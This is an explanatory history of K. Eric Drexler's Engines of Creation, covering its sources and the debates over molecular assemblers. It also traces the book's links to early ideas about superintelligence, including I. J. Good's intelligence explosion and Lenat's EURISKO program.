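# Molecular nanotechnology and posthuman visions of the 1980s, and their influence on ideas about superintelligence

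## What ideas did Engines of Creation build on?

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines the size of molecules would build objects with atomic precision. He expected such machines to make goods cheap and heal the body, but warned that they could end human life if people lost control of them or turned them into weapons. He also expected thinking machines to speed up all engineering. Several of the book's early readers later helped found AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm.

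Most of the ideas in *Engines of Creation* were older than the book. Drexler started from the debate over whether scarce resources would limit growth, and he drew on Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies, and the cryonics movement.

### The limits to growth and the way out through space

In March 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, businessmen and officials, presented a report called *The Limits to Growth*. The report used a computer model of the world economy and concluded that population and industry could not keep growing for another century on a finite planet. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin’*, scientists and economists attacked the method, but the report still prompted debate over whether societies needed a steady-state economy, population controls, and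 perhaps fewer personal freedoms. Four years later Governor Jerry Brown told the California legislature that the state was entering an era of limits.

Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton, had meanwhile been working on a way round the problem. In the autumn of 1969 he asked a seminar of his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation, and he came to think it was not. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a lot of energy, so he proposed building large, closed settlements in open space, each with its own ecology. He worked out the engineering in detail and estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme. A small meeting at Princeton in May 1974 put him on the front page of the *New York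 Times*, and he published his book *The High Frontier* in 1977.

Two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to campaign for the colonies. They named it after L5, one of the Lagrangian points, where gravitational forces balance so that an object stays roughly in place. The society never had more than about 5,000 members. More than two-thirds were under thirty-five, and most were single men.

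Drexler, born in California in 1955, was one of these young enthusiasts. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he worked as O'Neill's research assistant, spoke at conferences on manufacturing in space and helped organise the L5 Society. Between 1975 and 1982 he published on asteroid mining and on solar sails, thin metal sheets that sunlight pushes through space. In a 1977 essay he predicted that he would probably not die on this planet. McCray reports that Drexler disliked the talk of limits as much as O'Neill's other followers did, so the link between the Club of Rome and Drexler is documented, not just inferred from similar themes.

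Drexler's move from space settlement to molecular engineering came partly from his work on solar sails. A sail works better the thinner its film, and Drexler made such films himself, so he was already trying to do a job with as few atoms as possible. Both projects were also ways around the limits of the Earth's resources. O'Neill took the Earth's supply of land and ore as fixed and looked for more in space. Better control over atoms would let people do far more with the matter they already have, and would also make spacecraft light and strong. Drexler kept his interest in space, and *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on the world beyond Earth as well as one called "The Limits to Growth", after the Club of Rome's report.

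### Feynman's talk, and a Japanese word

Histories of nanotechnology usually begin with a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. In the talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he asked how small the laws of physics allow people to make things. His first example was the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which would fit on the head of a pin if its print were shrunk 25,000 times. Each dot in its half-tone pictures would still cover about a thousand atoms.

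Feynman then sketched a way to make small machines. Workers in atomic plants already handled radioactive material with mechanical hands that copied the movements of their own. He proposed making a quarter-scale set of these hands, using it to build a quarter-size lathe and a one-sixteenth-scale set of hands, and then repeating the process. Six rounds would reach roughly one four-thousandth of full size, and if every set built ten copies of the next, the result would be a million lathes. Materials would not be an obstacle. Each lathe would have about one 64-billionth of the volume of the original, so a billion of them would use less than 2 per cent of the metal in one ordinary lathe.

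A lathe four thousand times smaller than usual is still about the size of a grain of sand, and this scheme does not reach atoms. Feynman asked, as a separate and final question, what would happen if people could place atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability. He saw nothing in physics that ruled it out, but he offered no method. He joked that by the time physicists had the tools, chemists would know how to make any substance.

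*Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Christopher Toumey, 2008) examines whether Feynman's talk started nanotechnology. Toumey searched citation indexes and found three references to the talk in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. He also wrote to the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which gave researchers their first pictures of single atoms on a surface and later let them move atoms. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the microscope, replied that he and his colleague Gerd Binnig had not heard of the talk until years after their first publication.

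Feynman's influence on Drexler is less clear. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, presents his book as an elaboration of Feynman's vision, and McCray counts Feynman's talk among his inspirations, along with advances in microelectronics and protein engineering. But Drexler told Toumey that he found a mention of the talk in *Physics Today* while looking up references for his own first paper on the subject, published in 1981. By that account, he already had the idea, and Feynman lent it authority. The two met once, in 1981, at a party in Drexler's apartment in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Feynman came with his son Carl, who had belonged to an L5 chapter in Pasadena as a teenager. They discussed the idea's consequences and, by Drexler's account, took for granted that it was sound.

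The word "nanotechnology" has another origin. In 1974 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used "nano-technology" for machining and finishing materials to an accuracy of about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker, who became a backer of Drexler's work, credits Drexler with coining "nanotechnology" for engineering at the atomic scale and notes that the Japanese paper meant something entirely different. Taniguchi was refining established methods of cutting and polishing, while Drexler wanted to build things up from single molecules. Many later quarrels over what counts as nanotechnology arose because one word covers both.

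### Machines that copy themselves

A single molecular machine, even a perfect one, would be of little use because it handles so little matter at a time. Drexler proposed an assembler, a programmable machine that positions reactive molecules and can build other things, including more assemblers. If every assembler copies itself, one becomes about a billion after thirty doublings. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that a machine that copies itself is logically possible.

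There had seemed to be one. If a machine builds others from a plan, the plan for a copy must describe the whole machine, including the plan inside it, which must contain a description of itself, and so on without end. It also seems natural that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a reservoir full of floating parts, of about a dozen elementary kinds, and put four things into it:

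1. A builder, *A*, which constructs any machine whose description someone feeds to it.
2. A copier, *B*, which duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, *C*, which has *A* build the machine, has *B* copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
4. A description of the combined machine *A* + *B* + *C*, placed inside that machine.

The whole machine then makes another like itself. This causes no infinite regress, because the description covers only *A* + *B* + *C*, not itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. If it also includes a plan for another device *F*, each generation makes an *F* as well as a copy of itself, and a chance error in that plan changes *F* without stopping reproduction. He concluded that machines above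 a certain level of complexity can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, while those below it can make only simpler ones.

This result is about logic and leaves most of the engineering open. The history *From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann did not deal with fuel or energy, and that his machine could not repair itself. He worked out only one version in detail, on an abstract grid where one machine and its description filled about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified form of it on a computer until the 1990s. Living cells show that physical self-copying is possible, but they depend on a watery medium and a food supply, and critics of Drexler later asked how far his machines could do without either.

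### Cryonics

Before anyone had proposed such machines, Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, proposed a practice that could use them. In *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he circulated privately in 1962 and published commercially two years later, he argued that people should have themselves frozen at death. Because cold nearly stops decay, he reasoned, they could wait until medicine was able to cure their disease and repair the damage from freezing. The practice became known as cryonics. In January 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze its first patient, James Bedford, a retired psychology professor.

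Revival was the weak point of cryonics. As McCray notes, cryonicists largely left the method unexplained until the mid-1980s, pointing instead to the rapid progress of medicine. Drexler then proposed machines small enough to enter cells and repair them molecule by molecule. Feynman had described a cruder version in 1959, his friend Albert Hibbs's idea that a patient might "swallow the surgeon", a tiny device that would travel to the heart and cut out a faulty valve. The newsletter of the cryonics organisation Alcor was discussing "molecular engineering" as a route to revival two years before *Engines of Creation* came out, and cryonicists were among the first to take up the book. Their enthusiasm did not help Drexler's standing with academic scientists. Nor is it evidence that the repairs are possible, since a frozen brain may have lost information that no machine can restore.

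### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The thinking machines in Drexler's book have a separate ancestry. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1960 IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and he came to believe that networks of this sort were as likely a road to machine intelligence as ordinary programming. Out of this came Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of the paper is about how brains represent meaning. One paragraph made it famous, and its argument runs as follows:

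1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
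5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the writer James Barrat complains that quotations often leave out the proviso in the fifth step. The proviso matters because Good expected that people would have to ask the machine how to control it.

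The fourth step is the doubtful one. Even if a machine can out-design every human engineer, each further improvement may be harder than the last, and progress would then slow down instead of exploding. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and did not estimate how the difficulty rises. He did answer another objection, from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a man when there was a cheaper way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

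In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His paper opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping.

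*Engines of Creation* likewise argues that machines able to do engineering would speed up the making of better machines. That resemblance alone does not prove that Drexler took the idea from Good. Marvin Minsky, who taught at MIT and was one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was a nearer source of Drexler's confidence in the field. He wrote the book's foreword and later supervised Drexler's doctorate.

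### Transhumanism, posthuman, superintelligence, singularity

The writers around Drexler took some of their shared vocabulary from earlier writers. The biologist Julian Huxley used *transhumanism* in 1957 for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in his history of the movement, thinks this was probably the word's first appearance. Later transhumanists were less committed to remaining human and more specific about the means. They held that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits.

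A *posthuman* would be a being descended or made from humans, with abilities far beyond ours. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one, but an altered human or something else could be too.

The word *singularity* has had more than one meaning. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. This idea did not depend on intelligent machines. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

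### Chronology, 1959 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Feynman gives his talk on arranging atoms |
| 1962 | Ettinger circulates his proposal for cryonics |
| 1965 | Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion |
| 1972 | The Club of Rome presents *The Limits to Growth* |
| 1974 | O'Neill holds his Princeton meeting on space colonies; Taniguchi uses the word "nano-technology" |
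| 1975 | Henson and Meinel start the L5 Society |
| 1981 | Drexler publishes his first paper on molecular engineering |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute |
| 1988 | The roboticist Hans Moravec publishes *Mind Children*; the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* begins |
| 1990 | IBM researchers report spelling their company's name with single xenon atoms |
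| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, the technical case for his machines |
| 1993 | Vinge predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years |
| 2000 | President Clinton announces the US National Nanotechnology Initiative; Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley debate whether assemblers are possible |
| 2005 | The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
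| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2019 | Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence* |
| 2026 | Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler |

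## Could machines build things atom by atom?

Drexler (1981) first made the technical case for his machines in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Feynman had imagined large machines making smaller ones, and chipmakers were by then taking a similar top-down approach with light and chemicals. Drexler expected this approach to reach a limit, because chipmakers handle atoms in bulk and the graininess of matter causes flaws as the parts shrink. Cells build upwards from single molecules, so he proposed starting with their machinery.

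### From proteins to assemblers

The route in the 1981 paper has four steps:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins, the chain-like molecules that do most of the work in cells.
2. They design proteins that stick together in water to form machines, among them an arm that can hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a larger one.
3. These protein machines build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, with strong bonds running in every direction. The new machines do not need water and can use chemicals too reactive for a protein to handle.
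4. The second generation builds most things of technological interest, including more machines.

The last step on this route is the assembler described in *Engines of Creation*. A computer would control the position of the assembler's arm. Because the arm could work on one site without affecting an identical site beside it, it could build structures that chemists cannot make by mixing chemicals in a flask.

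In 1981 the obstacle was protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and chemists could not predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Drexler argued that designing a protein is easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because engineers can choose sequences whose folding is easy to predict. Natural selection favors proteins that fold, whether or not people can easily work out how. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

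He pointed to cells as evidence that molecules can work as machines. He listed fifteen ordinary machine parts, such as cables, pumps, bearings and clamps, and found a molecular counterpart for each. Bacteria swim with a rotary motor. The ribosome is a programmable machine that reads instructions copied from a gene and joins amino acids into a protein in the order they specify. Biochemists had taken ribosomes apart in a test tube and found that the parts reassembled on their own.

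Cells therefore prove that molecular machines can follow a program and build complicated things. But a ribosome makes only proteins, and cells contain nothing like the stiff, dry machines of the third step. Drexler argued that this doesn't make such machines impossible, because evolution can reach only what small changes lead to. Judging by what evolution has produced, he said, bone would be a better material than graphite composite and the wheel would be useless. His argument answers one objection to the stiff machines but isn't evidence that they would work.

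He openly argued by analogy, writing that nobody demands a formal proof that one could make a clock out of zirconium. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it was, because clockmakers had already made clocks out of other metals, and nobody had made a second-generation machine out of anything. Still, he made clear that anyone who denies the whole route must hold that protein design will stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the next generation.

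### What an engineer can know in advance

In Chapter 3 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that people can often foresee where a technology must end up, because physical law limits what any device can do. He did not think they could predict who would get there or when, because the pace depends on money, politics and discoveries that nobody has made yet.

He also distinguished engineers from scientists. A scientist looks for the one correct theory, and a single result that keeps contradicting a theory can refute it. An engineer can choose among many designs and needs only one that works well enough. Where knowledge is uncertain, the engineer can add a margin of safety or avoid the uncertain part.

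Drexler's example was Leonardo da Vinci, who sketched machines in the fifteenth century that his workshops could not have built properly. Leonardo did well with gears, levers and bearings because he could see how they behaved, but badly with flight because he didn't know how air moves around a wing. Drexler thought designers of molecular machines were in a better position, since physicists already understood how atoms and bonds behave.

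Critics could have used the same example, because nature can show that something is possible but is a poor guide to which artificial version will work. Birds showed Leonardo that flight was possible, as cells showed Drexler that molecular machines were, but aeroplanes do not fly by flapping their wings.

### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

A single assembler that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of carbon. Chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation* therefore works out how fast assemblers could multiply.

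Drexler assumed a replicator of about a billion atoms, instructions included, working at a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes, which is roughly how fast a bacterium divides in good conditions. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for thirty-six doublings, and

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736.

The book's figure of more than 68 billion is right. If each machine were made of a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the whole population would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and as much as the Earth in less than two. These figures are also right (they take 66 and 138 doublings), but he added that the chemicals would run out long before then.

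That proviso matters because each doubling uses as much raw material as all the earlier ones together, so growth soon slows to whatever rate the surroundings can support. Bacteria in a flask likewise multiply exponentially for some hours and then stop.

The machines would also need energy and give off heat. Suppose that each atom releases one electronvolt as it goes into place, a little over a quarter of the energy in a bond between two carbon atoms. A kilogram of replicators doubling every 1,000 seconds would then give off about 8 kilowatts, as much as three electric kettles. A factory could remove that heat, but a large mass of replicators without a cooling system would have to work more slowly or overheat.

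Copying errors reduce this total the most. If the arm misplaces one atom in a billion, the average copy contains one mistake, and only about 37 per cent of copies are perfect. If any mistake is fatal, ten hours produce about 80,000 machines instead of 69 billion. At one error in 10¹¹, the rate at which some cells miscopy DNA according to the 1981 paper, 99 per cent of copies are perfect and the total is about 57 billion. Drexler proposed inspecting parts and throwing out the bad ones, which would cut the error rate to roughly the original rate multiplied by the chance that the inspection misses a fault. If both are one in 100,000, the error rate falls to one in ten billion. He also wanted designs that keep working with some broken parts. Fast copying is therefore plausible for any machine with reliable chemistry, and the main dispute became whether an assembler could have it.

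### Design-ahead

Drexler thought engineers could model molecular devices on computers and finish the designs before any assembler existed, whereas people usually learn to use a new tool after they have it. He called this design-ahead. Once the first assembler worked, it would copy itself, and within days there would be enough assemblers to build the finished designs. He concluded that the change would be abrupt, with very little time between the first assembler and a flood of new products.

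The jump depends on two conditions. The designs have to work without years of testing, and the first assembler has to be general enough to build them. Drexler later weakened both. In 1990 he wrote that people were unlikely to build the devices he had described even once the tools arrived, because they would have better designs by then. On that account his drawings show what is possible but are not ready-made blueprints. In 2003 he described a staged approach, in which self-assembled machines working in liquid would give engineers limited control over reactions, which they would use to build systems with more control. If each stage can make only a slightly wider range of things than the last, the stored designs become buildable a few at a time rather than all at once.

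### What the chemists said

*Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) was an early public challenge to Drexler's ideas. Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a chemistry degree from MIT, took those ideas to chemists there. Robert Silby objected that molecules bend and vibrate, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Rick Danheiser thought some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom but would have great trouble letting go, because lone atoms stick to nearly anything.

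Drexler replied in the same issue of *Whole Earth Review*. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested building one atom at a time. An assembler, he said, would generally bring up a small reactive group on a tool with a standard handle, and a chemical reaction would move one or several atoms to the workpiece. On the structures said to be impossible, he argued that a molecule that reacts quickly with its neighbours in a flask can be stable in a machine that keeps them apart. Danheiser had agreed on this point when Drexler telephoned him.

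Garfinkel still doubted that a limited set of tools could build a wide variety of products, because in biology nearly every fragment needs its own specially shaped protein. He also complained that the argument could go on forever, since whenever someone proved one arrangement of atoms unstable, Drexler could draw another. He was right that refuting individual designs would never settle the matter, but Drexler needed only one family of designs that worked.

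Drexler's full technical answer was *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his MIT doctoral thesis. Part of it deals with Silby's point. Heat makes everything jiggle, and physics gives the typical displacement as

σ = √(*k*ᴮ*T* / *k*ₛ),

where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *k*ₛ the stiffness with which the arm holds its tip. At room temperature this gives:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nanometres off in a given direction |
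|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | about 12 in 100 |
| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in a million |
| 25 | 0.013 | about 1 in 100 trillion |

A tenth of a nanometre is about two-thirds of the distance between bonded carbon atoms. Errors from vibration fall off extremely fast as the arm gets stiffer, which is why Drexler wanted materials like diamond. Vibration is a problem, but engineers can calculate it and design around it.

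*Nanosystems* also describes desktop factories in which conveyors carry molecular parts to small arms, and larger arms join the results into larger parts. Machinery a million times smaller can run a million times faster, so Drexler expected enormous output for each kilogram of factory. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson judged that little in the book was likely to be very wrong, although he criticised Drexler's writing on other subjects. Calculating the positions of the parts does not show which bonds will form when they meet.

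### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and opened with his answer, "never". Hal Finney, a programmer who followed the subject, posted long extracts to an email list (2001) and remarked that the article had little new for readers who knew Smalley's criticisms.

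Smalley gave two reasons. Chemical bonds depend on all the atoms nearby, so a robot would need a finger for each of those atoms to control a reaction. Fingers are made of atoms too, and they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom would often cling to the finger and not come off in the right place. Garfinkel had raised this problem eleven years before.

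In April 2003 Drexler published an open letter calling this a straw man. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, and that the proposed assemblers do not need them either. When two molecules meet, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. In July he wrote again, noting that more than two months had passed since Smalley promised a reply. The Foresight Institute published this second letter as *Toward closure* (2003).

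The exchange finally appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, when *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contained four letters between them. Smalley apologised if he had misrepresented Drexler, and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. He then asked where the robot would get its enzymes, if it relied on them, and how it would replace damaged ones. He also wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing working in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had a way of doing such chemistry without water, he added, chemists had missed it for centuries.

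Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, he argued, and a machine would add control over where each reaction happens. It would line up reactants, hold them in place and keep them away from anything they should not touch. Smalley compared the idea to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and still doubted that a machine could ever perform more than a very few reactions reliably.

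Drexler had the better argument about the fingers. The 1981 paper already proposes positioning reactive molecules, so Smalley was arguing against a machine that Drexler had not designed, although *Engines of Creation* had encouraged the mistake with its loose talk of building things atom by atom. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the finger problems concern positional chemistry and have no bearing on whether a machine can copy itself.

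Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need water. Many work without it, as Drexler pointed out in a rejoinder published by the Kurzweil Library. In June 2004, Drexler wrote to *Chemical & Engineering News* that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse his argument about water.

But Smalley's last question was a good one. Drexler's calculations suggest that placing well-chosen reactants precisely would make the right reaction happen almost every time. Building anything complicated would take many such reactions. Only experiments can show how many exist, and by 2003 almost nobody had done any.

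### Hard machines or soft ones

Richard Jones, a British physicist, took Drexler more seriously than Smalley had, and his criticism is harder to answer. In *Soft Machines* (2004) he accepted that powerful molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but argued that Drexler was wrong to model his on ordinary factory machinery. Such machinery would be hard to run at the scale of a protein, where water behaves like treacle, molecules constantly collide with everything, and surfaces stick together on contact.

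In cells, random motion carries parts to where they are needed, stickiness folds proteins and joins them together, and floppy molecules that change shape when something binds to them act as motors. Jones therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to look more like biology than like small-scale mechanical engineering.

He also had specific doubts about diamond machinery. Atoms on the surface of a tiny piece of diamond may rearrange and spoil its shape. Friction between fast-moving parts could be much higher than Drexler estimated. And the inside of the factory has to be perfectly clean, so it must bring in raw material without letting in stray molecules.

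Drexler had answers to some of this. He had estimated friction in *Nanosystems*, and his point about bone and graphite also applies to Jones, since evolution may have produced soft, wet machines only because of where it started. Jones's problems don't show that hard machines would break a law of physics, but they do raise doubts about how engineers could get to them. As the table above shows, a soft protein arm with a stiffness of one newton per metre would be badly off target about one time in eight, yet soft arms are supposed to build the first stiff ones. Enzymes compensate for their softness by gripping their targets closely, but this limits each enzyme to a narrow task, as Garfinkel complained in 1990.

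### What the US government paid for

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, did not aim to build assemblers. Its definition of nanotechnology, which the US National Research Council quotes in *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers research on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, including work on new coatings, medical sensors and finer chip parts. Baum reports that Smalley, a leading advocate of the spending, thought talk of the technology's dangers threatened public support for it. The Foresight Institute, which was Drexler's own organisation, says Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for the funding. Even if he did, his chemical objections could still be right. According to Drexler, people used Smalley's article to defend the decision of the initiative's leaders to reject assemblers as a goal.

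At about the same time, Drexler was moving away from his most alarming image, "gray goo", his name for runaway replicators eating the living world. In 2004 he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term, and he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing could grow quickly without any machine able to copy itself in the wild. The doubling calculation would then apply to factories that make more factories under human control.

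Congress had meanwhile asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves, could make materials and devices. The committee found that it could and was already doing so. It also chose to consider the larger question of whether machines could build things atom by atom. In *Molecular Self-Assembly*, the resulting chapter of the 2006 review, it found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described devices nobody could yet build. The committee compared them, fairly favorably, to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, published decades before rockets did so.

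The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become, or which research would lead to them. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the key ideas, a position far from both Smalley's "never" and the coordinated engineering effort that Drexler had asked for.

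### What exists in 2026

Protein design has developed as Drexler predicted, though not quite for the reasons he gave. By 1988 he could cite alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch while the problem of predicting how natural proteins fold was still unsolved. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of its size. In 2009 the Foresight Institute took a protein designed from basic rules at the University of Pennsylvania as decisive proof of his argument.

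The large gains came later. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, after training on structures that biologists had already worked out. Similar neural networks then made design far easier. David Baker of the University of Washington won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the rest. Drexler was right that design did not have to wait for prediction, but it advanced quickly only after neural networks had been trained on the natural proteins that he thought engineers could mostly ignore.

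Drexler also wrote in 1981 that engineers could tolerate a low success rate because successes accumulate. However, many of the proteins designed so far only bind to a chosen target, so they correspond to clamps in his list of machine parts.

In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues in Baker's laboratory reported designing proteins that fit together as an axle inside a ring, although nothing drives the axle round. Courbet also spoke about designing protein nanomachines at a workshop that year (Foresight Institute, *Designing Molecular Machines Workshop Report*, 2022). DNA has proved easier than protein to build shapes from. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed that a couple of hundred short strands could fold a long one into almost any flat pattern, a method called DNA origami, and in 2018 a German group used an electric field to swing a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long. Drexler had allowed for this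 in 1981, when he wrote that another chain-like molecule with predictable folding could stand in for protein. However, DNA arms are soft and place things to within nanometres, not fractions of an atom's width.

Chemists have also made molecular motors, and won the 2016 Nobel Prize for them. Contrary Research notes in a report for investors that the chemists who built a molecular "car" on such motors used ordinary synthesis rather than placing atoms one by one. David Leigh's group in Manchester came closer to Drexler's idea in 2013, when it made a molecular ring that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them.

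Scanning probe microscopes can place single atoms without protein machines. Early experiments mostly moved metal atoms on very cold metal surfaces, where the bonds are weak. Removing single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface is more useful, because the pattern survives at room temperature and can guide later chemical reactions. Researchers in Australia used this method in the early 2000s to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, and have since made transistors that way. The work is still slow and limited to flat, very clean surfaces. At one atom a second, a single tip would need more than thirty years to handle the billion atoms in one of Drexler's replicators.

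Of the three positions that Drexler said a sceptic could take, the one about protein design is now plainly wrong. Few people would defend the claim that proteins cannot form complex machines, given what cells do, but engineers have so far designed only parts and simple assemblies of such machines. Nobody has built a protein arm that follows a program and holds a reactive tool to a workpiece. In 2022 Drexler said that people were still building tools to build tools to build the tools they would need. Smalley and Jones had their strongest doubts about the third step, which remains untried. No designed protein machine has yet built a working part, bond by bond, out of anything as stiff as diamond.

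## What did Engines of Creation say about thinking machines?

An assembler can only build what somebody has designed, and no team of engineers could draw a product with trillions of parts. In Chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, "Thinking Machines", Drexler assigned much of this design work to computers. He expected automated engineering to bring assemblers sooner, and assemblers to lead to much faster computers.

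### Technical AI and social AI

The chapter starts by arguing from evolution. Brains arose through variation and selection, without a planner, so Drexler saw no reason why engineers could not make a thinking machine out of ordinary matter. He then discussed the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing the test takes a great deal of knowledge about people that a machine would not need to design a bearing.

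Drexler separated *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world, from *social AI*, which deals with human minds. One system might do both, but he expected good technical AI to come sooner. Computers are suited to engineering because a program can propose a design, calculate whether it would work, keep the better versions and try again. Software already did some engineering tasks in the 1980s, such as laying out the wiring of chips, and each improvement would pay for itself long before anyone called the software intelligent. He doubted anyone would halt the work while companies and governments were competing.

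Drexler also thought technical AI would matter more than conversational AI, because it would speed up the rest of technology. A machine that could only hold a conversation would do little to bring assemblers closer.

### EURISKO

Drexler's most striking example of a machine that invents things was EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics by altering known concepts according to rules of thumb, or heuristics. As Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM stopped making progress because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new areas it reached. Lenat therefore had EURISKO treat heuristics as concepts too, so that it could alter them in the same way.

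The program became known for winning a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Each entrant in the national tournament had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a space fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, describes typing in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then repeated a cycle:

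1. It altered a fleet and simulated a battle against another version, which took between two and thirty minutes.
2. It compared the winner with the loser and framed rules that would account for the difference.
3. It checked those rules against earlier battles, and fought new ones if several rules survived.
4. It used the remaining rules to narrow the next round of alterations.

After 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. The fleet included one tiny, agile boat that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had come across this idea when a losing side had only a lifeboat left and the enemy could not destroy it. Nearly every other entrant brought about twenty large ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO had 81 ships left to the enemy's 15 after the first exchange of fire, and the enemy had none after the fifth.

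EURISKO won the 1981 Traveller tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a different fleet, mostly fast ships without armour. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

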